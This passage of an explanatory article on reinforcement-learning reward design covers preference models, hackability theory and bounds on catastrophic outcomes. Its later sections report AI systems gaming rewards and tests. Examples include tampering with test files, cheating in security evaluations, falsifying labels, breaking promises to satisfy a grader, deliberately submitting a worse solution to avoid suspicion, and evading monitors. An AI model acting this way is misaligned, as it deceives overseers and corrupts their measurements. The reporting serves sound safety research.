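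The risk check uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Suppose a completed trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving breaks even with staying parked at five completed trips per crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. By this measure, all nine rewards would accept a driver less safe than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest of them would accept one who crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

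For the same trips, a designer who would accept only one crash per million kilometres needs a crash penalty of about 1,000,000. One objection is that such a large penalty would teach an agent that starts out driving badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with either a reasonably good policy or a small penalty that rises to its full size during training. The designer should also check whether the learning program clips large rewards, which could undo the penalty.

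### Trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards. All eight had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until they were satisfied with the trained agent. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

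A reward may suit only the learning program used to test it. Booth and colleagues returned to the hungry and thirsty agent and trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent free of hunger, then changed one setting of the program and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11, so a reward's success at one setting barely predicted its success at the other.

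Changing the learning algorithm could matter even more. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. These results cover one small domain, and a fixed training time favours rewards that suit a program's speed. Still, they are a good reason to distrust comparisons between algorithms when researchers tuned the reward on only one.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for the same task in an hour. All the algorithms provided could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. For 16 of the 30, the best policy under their final reward failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

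One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranks the four conditions sensibly, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent keeps collecting 0.3 there, while on a trip to the food it risks becoming thirsty as well and receiving −1 per step. Most participants (83%) designed rewards by asking how good each condition was, which is closer to describing a value function than a reward. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

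Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards. They counted a participant as overfitting if any reward the participant had rejected did much better than the final one on at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is easy to meet when rankings differ so much between algorithms, so the figure is weaker evidence of bad design than the 16 rewards that failed outright.

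### Goals or points?

Rewards can be hard to design even for experts. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), a study in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, tested whether ordinary users do better by stating a goal, meaning a list of facts that should be true at the end. Its fifteen participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course, watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then tried to specify each behaviour twice, once as a goal, by ticking facts to achieve, and once as a reward, by filling in a table of points.

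Participants got 18% of the goals right and 47% of the rewards. The usual mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only for a while. People ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase", for example, although the robot had put it down by the end. Points for picking up the suitcase do no such harm, because the robot can earn them on the way. Rani and colleagues then ran two follow-ups:

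| Version | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| main study (15 people) | 18% | 47% |
| videos that highlighted changing facts (5 people) | 73% | 67% |
| points for facts only, not for actions (15 people) | 67% | 67% |

The large lead for rewards depended on how the task was presented, but the expected advantage for goals did not appear. Another 15 people predicted behaviour about equally well from a goal (93%) and from a reward (91%). In the main study, writing rewards took nearly twice as long as writing goals, and 87% of participants found goals easier.

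These participants had an easier task than Booth's experts. They reproduced a behaviour they had just seen, in an environment with no randomness, and had only six or seven facts to consider. The standard was also lenient, since a reward counted as correct even if other behaviours earned just as much. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the findings don't show that non-experts could write a safe reward for a real car.

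### Scoring a reward by its rankings

Training an agent to test each version of a reward is slow, and it mixes up the quality of the reward with that of the learning program. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids both problems. It takes a set of trajectories (courses of events) that start in the same state, ranks them once by the true reward and once by the candidate reward, and compares the rankings with Kendall's tau. Here are three six-step histories of the robot, all starting from a clean floor:

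| History | True return | With plain bonus | With potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rest six times | 4.69 | 4.69 | 3.64 |
| spill, clean, then rest four times | 3.69 | 5.49 | 2.64 |
| spill and clean three times | 2.22 | 6.66 | 1.18 |

The plain bonus scores −1 because it completely reverses the order, while the potential-based bonus keeps the order and scores 1. Calculating these scores requires a way to rank the histories but no training.

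A high score doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. The coefficient counts every pair of trajectories equally, while an agent looks for the trajectory with the highest reward. A reward could rank 499 of 500 trajectories correctly, put a disastrous one first, and still score above 0.99. The score also covers only the trajectories in the sample, which may not include those an agent would find by exploiting an error in the reward.

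### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person who can't say how many points a ruined rug should cost may still be able to say which of two outcomes is better. The standard way to turn such answers into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that people usually choose the outcome with the higher return, but make more mistakes when the returns are close:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U₁ − U₂))

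U₁ and U₂ are the returns of the two trajectories. If the returns are the robot's values of 10 and 9.76, the model predicts that a person will choose the better trajectory 56% of the time. Multiplying every reward by ten raises this to 92%. The scale of a utility function is normally arbitrary, but here it represents how consistently the person chooses. A program then searches for the reward that makes the person's actual answers most probable.

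The comparisons usually come from an agent's actual behavior, which is a problem if the data includes bad driving or bad medical treatment. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) presents a method called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which uses imaginary trajectories instead.

In its first stage, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator. They start from a description of the task and of what the agent can observe. They list what people might care about, drop whatever the observations can't measure, and write a short program to measure each remaining item. They also guess the range that each measurement's total could span over a trajectory. For the cleaning robot, the measurements might be the number of clean steps and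 the number of ruined rugs, if the sensors can detect damage and one of the models mentions rugs.

In the second stage, a person says which of two combinations of totals, picked at random from these ranges, is better. Suppose a clean step is worth 1 and we want to set the penalty for a ruined rug. If the person prefers 80 clean steps and an intact rug to 100 clean steps and a ruined one, the penalty is above 20. If they would accept a ruined rug to get 100 clean steps instead of 50, it is below 50. A question about 65 clean steps with an intact rug would then split the remaining range in half. EARS similarly chooses pairs on which the rewards that fit the earlier answers disagree most. The two options never differ in more than two measurements, which should make them easier to compare.

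Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes and self-driving cars on a motorway. Each had two different true rewards to recover. In the most practical version, a language model read a description of the goals and answered the questions. For comparison, a language model read the same description and wrote a reward function directly. One kind of description was what a careful person might write, and the other was more detailed, because its author had seen the true reward. The table gives Trajectory Alignment Coefficients for four of the six true rewards:

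| True reward | Ordinary description: written directly | Ordinary description: EARS | Detailed description: written directly | Detailed description: EARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pandemic: few critical cases, mild and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| diabetes: health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| diabetes: treatment cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
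| traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The biggest gain was on health risk, although the directly written rewards varied widely there between the three runs. EARS did badly on the other traffic reward, which combines speed, safe distances and gentle acceleration. With the detailed description, it scored 0.20, against 0.17 for direct writing. With the ordinary description, it did worse than direct writing. On the other pandemic reward, which also penalises tightening the rules while infections are low, EARS reached only 0.32 with the detailed description.

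When answers came from the true reward instead of a language model, EARS needed far fewer of them than a standard method that learned from real trajectories. That comparison is biased in favour of EARS. The true reward can't score imaginary trajectories directly, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they used for the final score. The results in the table don't have this problem, but the 500 trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward, so they may contain few examples of behaviour that would exploit a mistake in the learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train an agent on the new rewards or have people answer the questions, and they leave open whether people can judge trajectories that may be physically impossible.

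### From objectives to weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) describes a procedure for people who aren't experts. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, a driver wants to avoid traffic and roadworks to save time, so the fundamental objective is a short trip, measured by its duration. Asking why the car should drive smoothly leads to passenger comfort, which a satisfaction score could measure.

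The first step often gives more measurements than the reward needs. The second step therefore draws a graph of which measurements cause which others, gives each one a penalty for being included, and finds the set with the lowest total penalty that covers everything the designer cares about. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or if all its causes are covered. Shi and Knox show that a standard algorithm for network flows solves this problem efficiently.

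This step could bring back the trouble with shaping. Suppose only mopping and spilling affect how clean a floor is, and both are easier to count than dirt is to detect. The set that is easiest to measure could then leave out cleanliness, and a robot rewarded for mopping would keep mopping a clean floor. Elsewhere, Knox advises specifying how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, so a designer would do well to keep the final outcomes in the reward even when they are harder to measure.

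The last step finds the weights by asking which of two invented trajectories is better, as in the rug example, but with many weights at once. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of weights, and each extra digit of precision adds a fixed number of questions per weight. This efficiency depends on reliable answers. If someone thinks a rug is worth 40 clean steps but mistakenly answers as if it were worth less than 35, the method permanently discards the right weight. The Bradley-Terry model requires more answers but can still work when some of them are wrong.

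### Rewards for language models

Developers of language models combine several kinds of reward. For qualities such as helpfulness, people or other models compare pairs of responses. Developers then train a preference model on those comparisons, often with the Bradley-Terry formula, and use it to score new responses. Knox doesn't consider such a model a reward function in the usual sense. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of points for passing unit tests, which a model can also earn by tampering with the tests. For work with no single right answer, such as medical advice or a research report, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have another language model grade the response. The rubric makes the developer's priorities explicit,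 much as the weights do in Shi and Knox's procedure, but each score depends on the grader's judgement.

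## What goes wrong when the reward is not what the designer meant?

People often use the term "reward hacking" when a language model tampers with its unit tests, and they use it for many other failures too. These failures are of several kinds, and a better reward function prevents only some of them.

### Four kinds of failure

A reward is *misspecified* if it doesn't express what the designer wants, which can be true before any agent has trained on it. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool that lets students misspecify a reward on purpose. An agent walks across a grid of 25 squares to a goal with a reward of 10. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and falling into either of two pits ends the game with a reward of −10. If students change the pit reward to 5, the agent starts diving into pits because it hasn't explored enough to find the best policy, which is still to walk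 to the goal. At the tool's discount of 0.95, that policy has a value of 6.38 from the start, compared with 4.00 for the nearest pit. At a pit reward of 20, the nearest pit has a value of about 16.9, and diving in becomes the best policy.

The agent behaves the same way whether its reward is bad or its learning is poor, so a designer who only watches it can't tell which is the problem. Jueng wants students to compare the behaviour with the best policy. That is easy on 25 squares, but in a large problem nobody knows what the best policy is.

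*Reward hacking* happens when an agent raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) introduces its theory with the best-known case. In 2016, Clark and Amodei trained an agent at OpenAI to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to circle through the same three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race.

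*Reward tampering* means interfering with whatever produces the reward, such as a sensor, a file of test answers or the memory that stores the reward. In one case, GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving changes to it, was being tested by comparing a program's output with a file of correct answers, and it passed the test by deleting the file.

Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of hacking, and point out that a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state recorded its effects. The line between tampering and other hacking is blurred. In 2017 a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This could be described as exploiting a poor view or as tampering with a sensor by blocking it. The distinction still matters for repairs, because a designer who corrects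 the reward formula but leaves the sensor within the agent's reach hasn't dealt with tampering.

The remaining kind, *goal misgeneralisation*, can happen even when the reward is right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was already for collecting the coin, so there was nothing in it to correct, but moving the coin around during training would have helped.

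The cleaning robot could fail in all these ways:

| Failure | What happens to the robot | Does correcting the reward formula help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| misspecified reward | the designer pays 1 only for turning a dirty floor into a clean one | yes |
| reward hacking | the robot spills so that it has something to clean | yes |
| reward tampering | the robot hangs a cloth over the dirt sensor | not while it can reach the sensor |
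| goal misgeneralisation | floors were dirty only by day in training, so it cleans whenever it is light | no |

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

The reward in the first row of the table resembles the earlier shaping bonus for cleaning, except that it is now the whole reward. With the usual discount of 0.9 and a clean floor to start with, the robot's two policies have these values:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
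| --- | --- | --- |
| always rest | 0 | 10 |
| always spill | 4.19 | 4.19 |

Spilling has the same value under both rules because a robot that never rests gets reward only for cleaning up, and both rules give a reward of 1 for that. The designer wants the robot to rest, but the proxy gives no reward for resting. The two rewards therefore rank the policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues turn this into a definition. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its value under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

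J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is unhackable if improving a policy by one can never make it worse by the other. Ties are allowed, so a reward that gives every policy the same value is unhackable when paired with any other reward, but it is useless as a proxy. Two rewards that rank all policies identically are also unhackable, and the proxy is then as good as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues ask whether anything lies between these extremes. A designer would like a simpler reward that leaves out some details and is still safe.

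The answer is no if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random. Their example of a three-room house shows why. The owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and bedroom. This proxy is safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because a policy that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more rewarded room and gives up at most one room, the kitchen.

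Now suppose the robot can clean a room with some probability, rather than always or never. One policy always cleans only the attic, so it scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The first policy scores 0.1 higher on the proxy, even though the owner would much prefer the second.

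The general argument uses the same idea as the break-even chances in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. A robot can mix them by tossing a biased coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's value rises steadily under both rewards.

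Any other policy π must then be exactly as good as some mixture under the first reward and some, possibly different, mixture under the second. If λ were 0.4 for the first mixture and 0.6 for the second, the mixture at 0.5 would be better than π under the first reward and worse under the second, which would make the pair hackable. So the two values of λ must be equal for every policy. Since λ determines a policy's place in the ranking, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

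This version works only if the robot remembers the coin toss. For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues use the same weighted sums of rewards as Alice's algorithm. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift the weights in every direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards agree about all such directions, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. Because small changes are enough, the problem remains even if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy.

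A finite set of policies leaves room for safe proxies, because there are gaps between the policies and the agent can't slip through them. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set has non-trivial unhackable pairs, and the deterministic policies of a finite MDP form such a set. Even then, a designer can easily get it wrong. With three rooms and no randomness:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? | Policies that disagree |
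| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | attic only; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | attic and bedroom; kitchen only |

The last two rows differ only in how much the owner values the kitchen, which the proxy ignores in both. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail in the reward.

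Most training methods choose actions at random at least some of the time, so the result for stochastic policies is the relevant one for them. But the definition of hackability is very strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if no training run would ever move from one to the other, and however little the owner would lose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that these conservative definitions weaken their practical conclusion. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for a simplified reward, but it doesn't imply that an agent trained on one will hack it.

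### More capable agents, worse results

Whether hacking happens also depends on how good the agent is at finding high-reward policies. If a robot with the dirty-to-clean reward plans only one step ahead, resting and spilling on a clean floor both yield 0. If it breaks ties by resting, it achieves the full true value of 10. With the same reward, a robot that plans two steps ahead finds that spilling and then cleaning yields 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it spills, and the true value falls to 4.19.

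In 2022 Pan and colleagues studied this experimentally with more capable agents, using deliberately misspecified proxy rewards that they built by hand for several quite different environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings. In some cases both rewards rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed abruptly while the proxy kept climbing.

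A designer who watched only the first part of such a run would conclude that the proxy was working. Improvements in training can have similarly unexpected results. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, that learned to do cartwheels under a better training method and went so fast that it broke the simulator.

Pan and colleagues chose rewards that were wrong in interesting ways, so the five-out-of-nine result doesn't estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. The abrupt collapses are more informative because they mean that good results from a weak agent are poor evidence about a stronger one trained on the same reward.

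### Cheating in tests

Researchers now look for similar behaviour in language models, often by giving them a task with rules and checking whether the models break the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. The tasks described in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* involve breaking into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string, called a flag. Each task has an intended route to the flag and some forbidden shortcuts. All five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules at least occasionally. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs.

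Cheating on a test is evidence of habits a model has after training, which could come from a faulty reward, human text or a misunderstanding of the rules. It isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because a model normally gets no reward during a test. Cheating also distorts the results, since a model that gets the flag in a hacking test by a forbidden shortcut appears to have a skill it may not have.

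A newer model can cheat less in tests than an older one. *A Science of Scheming* summarises tests by Apollo Research, a company that checks AI models for deception. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Apollo tested for a July 2026 release, falsified data labels in 36% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra, two months later, did so in 0.17%. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra said it might be in a test, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently when it doesn't. Apollo also had only three days with Astra, and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

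Experiments that train models in faulty environments address more directly where the habit of exploiting loopholes starts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* uses four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that the model isn't told about. One allows reward tampering, and another lets the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes.

Some models learn to exploit flawed rewards more readily than others. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, covers about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Models from the Qwen family were very slow to learn to hack unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models were much quicker to carry the habit over from one coding problem to another. So for a model to learn to exploit a loophole, it has to stumble on it often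 enough for training to reinforce it, just as the robot had to spill at least once before it could learn that spilling earned reward.

### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A model could learn a separate trick for each loophole, or it could learn to work out what its grader (usually an automatic checker or another model) will score highly and do that. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests is reward hacking, even if it never reasons about the grader. A reward-seeking model may never hack, because doing the task properly is often the most reliable way to score well.

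Normally the two possibilities are hard to separate. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker and a model that cares about the developers' intentions do the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, and trained a model on them. In these documents, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. A second copy of the model learned from documents with the preferences the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is

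gap = (rate of the style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (rate when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. The documents have to mention both parties because a model given documents about only the grader may infer that users want the same thing. In early trials that mentioned only one party, this happened so often that the measure didn't work.

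Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. Gaps that didn't involve the grader, such as between users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more obedient to everybody.

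The most striking result concerns honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The models broke their promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
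| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it learned from any documents, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty therefore made it far more honest, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. This is partly good news for a developer with a reliable grader, but the honesty depends on the grader. If the model concludes that nobody is checking, or that the checker cares about something else, it has no evident reason to keep its promises.

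Training on hacks seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, had taught a copy of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That copy's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A copy of another model, Kimi K2.5, trained in a similar way, changed much less, but Redwood says it had also learned the hacking less thoroughly.

These results come from one training run and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, so they don't measure how the finished product behaves. The upward trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party for reasons unrelated to training. Swapping the preferences between the two copies rules out the simplest such explanation, a general bias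 towards one coding style, but it doesn't rule out that documents about graders are more memorable.

They also cite signs of the same tendency in other models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These isolated cases can't establish how common reward-seeking is, but they are hard to explain as simple habits.

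### Why variety might make it worse

Training on a wide range of tasks may not cure bad habits in the way that moving the coin would have. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also reports tests of the framework on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

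A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a training run reinforces 1,000 attempts, and each reinforcement raises the odds of using the same strategy again by 1%. If there are 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 10 reinforcements, which raise its odds by a factor of 1.1. A strategy that works in all of them can get up to 1,000, which raise its odds by a factor of about 21,000. It could start out thousands of times rarer than the trick and still end up more common. With a single environment, the trick could also get all 1,000 reinforcements, so the general strategy would have no advantage.

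*Physics of RL* proposed a similar hypothesis earlier, based on a toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by roughly the same factor.

The calculation leaves out an important competing strategy, which is doing what the user asked. With perfect graders, this would earn as much reward as reward-seeking in every environment, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over honesty. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when a grader makes a mistake that a reward-seeker can exploit, and in a large collection of environments some graders will. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such mistakes are and on which strategy the model is more inclined to try at first. We can't settle either question with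 toy models, but we might with measurements during real training runs.

### Can designers patch the reward?

One reason for optimism is that developers have often seen these failures and fixed them. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that were supposed to walk to a target, but got tall, rigid ones that reached it by falling over. Making taller creatures start further away solved the problem.

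The dirty-to-clean reward is easy to patch too, since a penalty of more than 0.88 per spill makes resting the best policy. But suppose the robot can also open the front door, which lets in enough dust to make the floor dirty. The penalty doesn't apply because nothing was spilled, so the robot goes back to dirtying the floor in order to clean it. The patch blocked one way of exploiting the mistake without correcting it. A reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor would have removed the incentive both to spill the bucket and to open the door.

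Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, measures how well a patch works when the designer knows exactly what is wrong. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and has 40 steps to carry the dirt to a bin, one unit at a time. It can also put a rug over the dirt. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and a rise in this count is the proxy reward. The true reward is 1 for each unit that reaches the bin. Osei adds a cost of 1 for each of the two ways in which the robot can fool the sensor:

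| What happens to a unit of dirt | Proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the robot puts it in the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the robot covers it with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same is true of the totals for an episode. If the program stops the robot once its total cost reaches a limit K, the true total can never fall more than K below the proxy total. Osei didn't test such a limit. The program instead subtracted twice the cost from the robot's reward, which discourages cheating without forbidding it.

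A deep Q-network trained on the sensor alone ended with a sensor count of 23 out of a possible 24. It covered two units of dirt and delivered none. The agent with the penalty also reached 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four units. (The first agent's figures don't quite add up. The count starts at 20, so a count of 23 means that three units had vanished, but Osei's check of the totals includes only two.)

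The penalty alone can't explain this improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest deliveries. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the true reward fell back towards the first agent's level. So the penalty discouraged hiding dirt, but the robot apparently needed the demonstrations to learn what to do instead. Osei didn't run a comparison to separate the two effects, and used a single layout for all the training.

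The second agent also finished its final run still carrying a unit of dirt, which is gaming by Osei's own definition. The discount may partly explain this. The robot gets 1 as soon as it picks up the dirt, while the penalty of 2 comes only at the end. At a discount of 0.95, a penalty 20 steps away counts as just 0.72, so a robot that can't reach the bin in time gains by picking the dirt up.

The true reward in this experiment is the proxy reward minus the cost, so anyone who can compute the cost could have computed the true reward and used that from the start. This limits what the experiment can show about real applications, where nobody can measure the true reward, even though Osei stresses that the agent never sees it here either. The guarantee also holds only while the table is complete, because a constraint is a good remedy for a known gap but can't find unknown ones. If the robot found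 a third way to fool the sensor, the proxy would rise with no true reward and no cost.

Developers of language models can't list every hack, so they may use a monitor to flag suspicious attempts and penalise those. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that this can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. The penalty makes the monitor's verdict part of the reward, and that verdict is also a proxy for what the developers want. Biologists met the same difficulty in a 2011 experiment with digital organisms. They tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced too fast. Mutants soon appeared that recognised the test and "played dead" in it. When the researchers removed the clues that identified the test, new mutants played dead at random, and some of them passed.

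Hu and colleagues propose keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward. When the monitor flags a hack, their method uses that attempt to update only a designated set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could also prevent hacks that the monitor could not detect, presumably because training had stored related behavior in the same parameters. They have tested the method only with small models and simple monitors. It also would not correct a reward whose flaw no monitor ever flags, such as one that leaves out the rug.

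## How much must a designer specify when the environment is not known?

Designers can patch only the reward flaws that somebody has noticed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound, in bits, on how much a designer would have to specify beforehand for a very capable agent to be safe without patches. Whether the bound matters in practice depends on two numbers that nobody has measured and on some strong assumptions about what people want.

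### The designer writes first

The agent picks a policy, and the environment turns it directly into an outcome, so the model has no individual steps. An outcome can be as detailed as a record of everything the agent will ever observe. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer can't write this reward out exactly, so the agent gets a proxy reward that also depends only on the outcome.

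The designer writes the proxy without knowing the environment. Formally, the proxy is conditionally independent of the environment given the true reward. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The cleaning robot, for example, would know everything about a house that its designer had never seen.

Marklund and colleagues measure how much the designer has specified by the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts about the true reward that the proxy conveys. If the designer sends a message of fixed length and the agent builds the proxy from it, the message must contain at least that many bits. The message could be code, written principles or people's answers to comparison questions.

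### Two kinds of ignorance

Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability doesn't distinguish a small loss from a disaster. Marklund and colleagues define a disaster by comparing two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants.

An uninformed policy is chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The best expected true reward from such a policy is called the "contemporary value", which is roughly the value of carrying on as before.

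The other agent knows the environment perfectly but maximises an uninformed reward, such as an untrained network's scores for camera images. With enough capability, it would rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score highest. The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward from optimising such a reward. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to 0 and far below the contemporary value. They place a safety threshold between the two values and call anything below it catastrophic.

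One practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and random changes to the code would be unlikely to pass review. But suppose the agent is penalized for outages and rewarded for passing simulation tests. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a serious blackout.

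The large gap between the two values is an assumption about the world, and the same three researchers have since looked for a better definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They note that random actions could do great harm in some environments. They also reject a definition based on a competent agent with an unrelated goal, which they used in an early version of the March paper, because it relies on facts about what such an agent would achieve.

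Their new upper reference point is the value if nobody deploys an agent. The lower one is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences and drawn from the simplest possible probability distribution. In Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, this could mean blocks scattered at random where a city had stood. Harm is then a matter of degree. In their grid example the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that left the value at 3.9 would have undone half of what people had to lose, while one that broke a vase would have undone very little. The theorem in the March paper still uses the older definition.

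### Paying for a contingency plan

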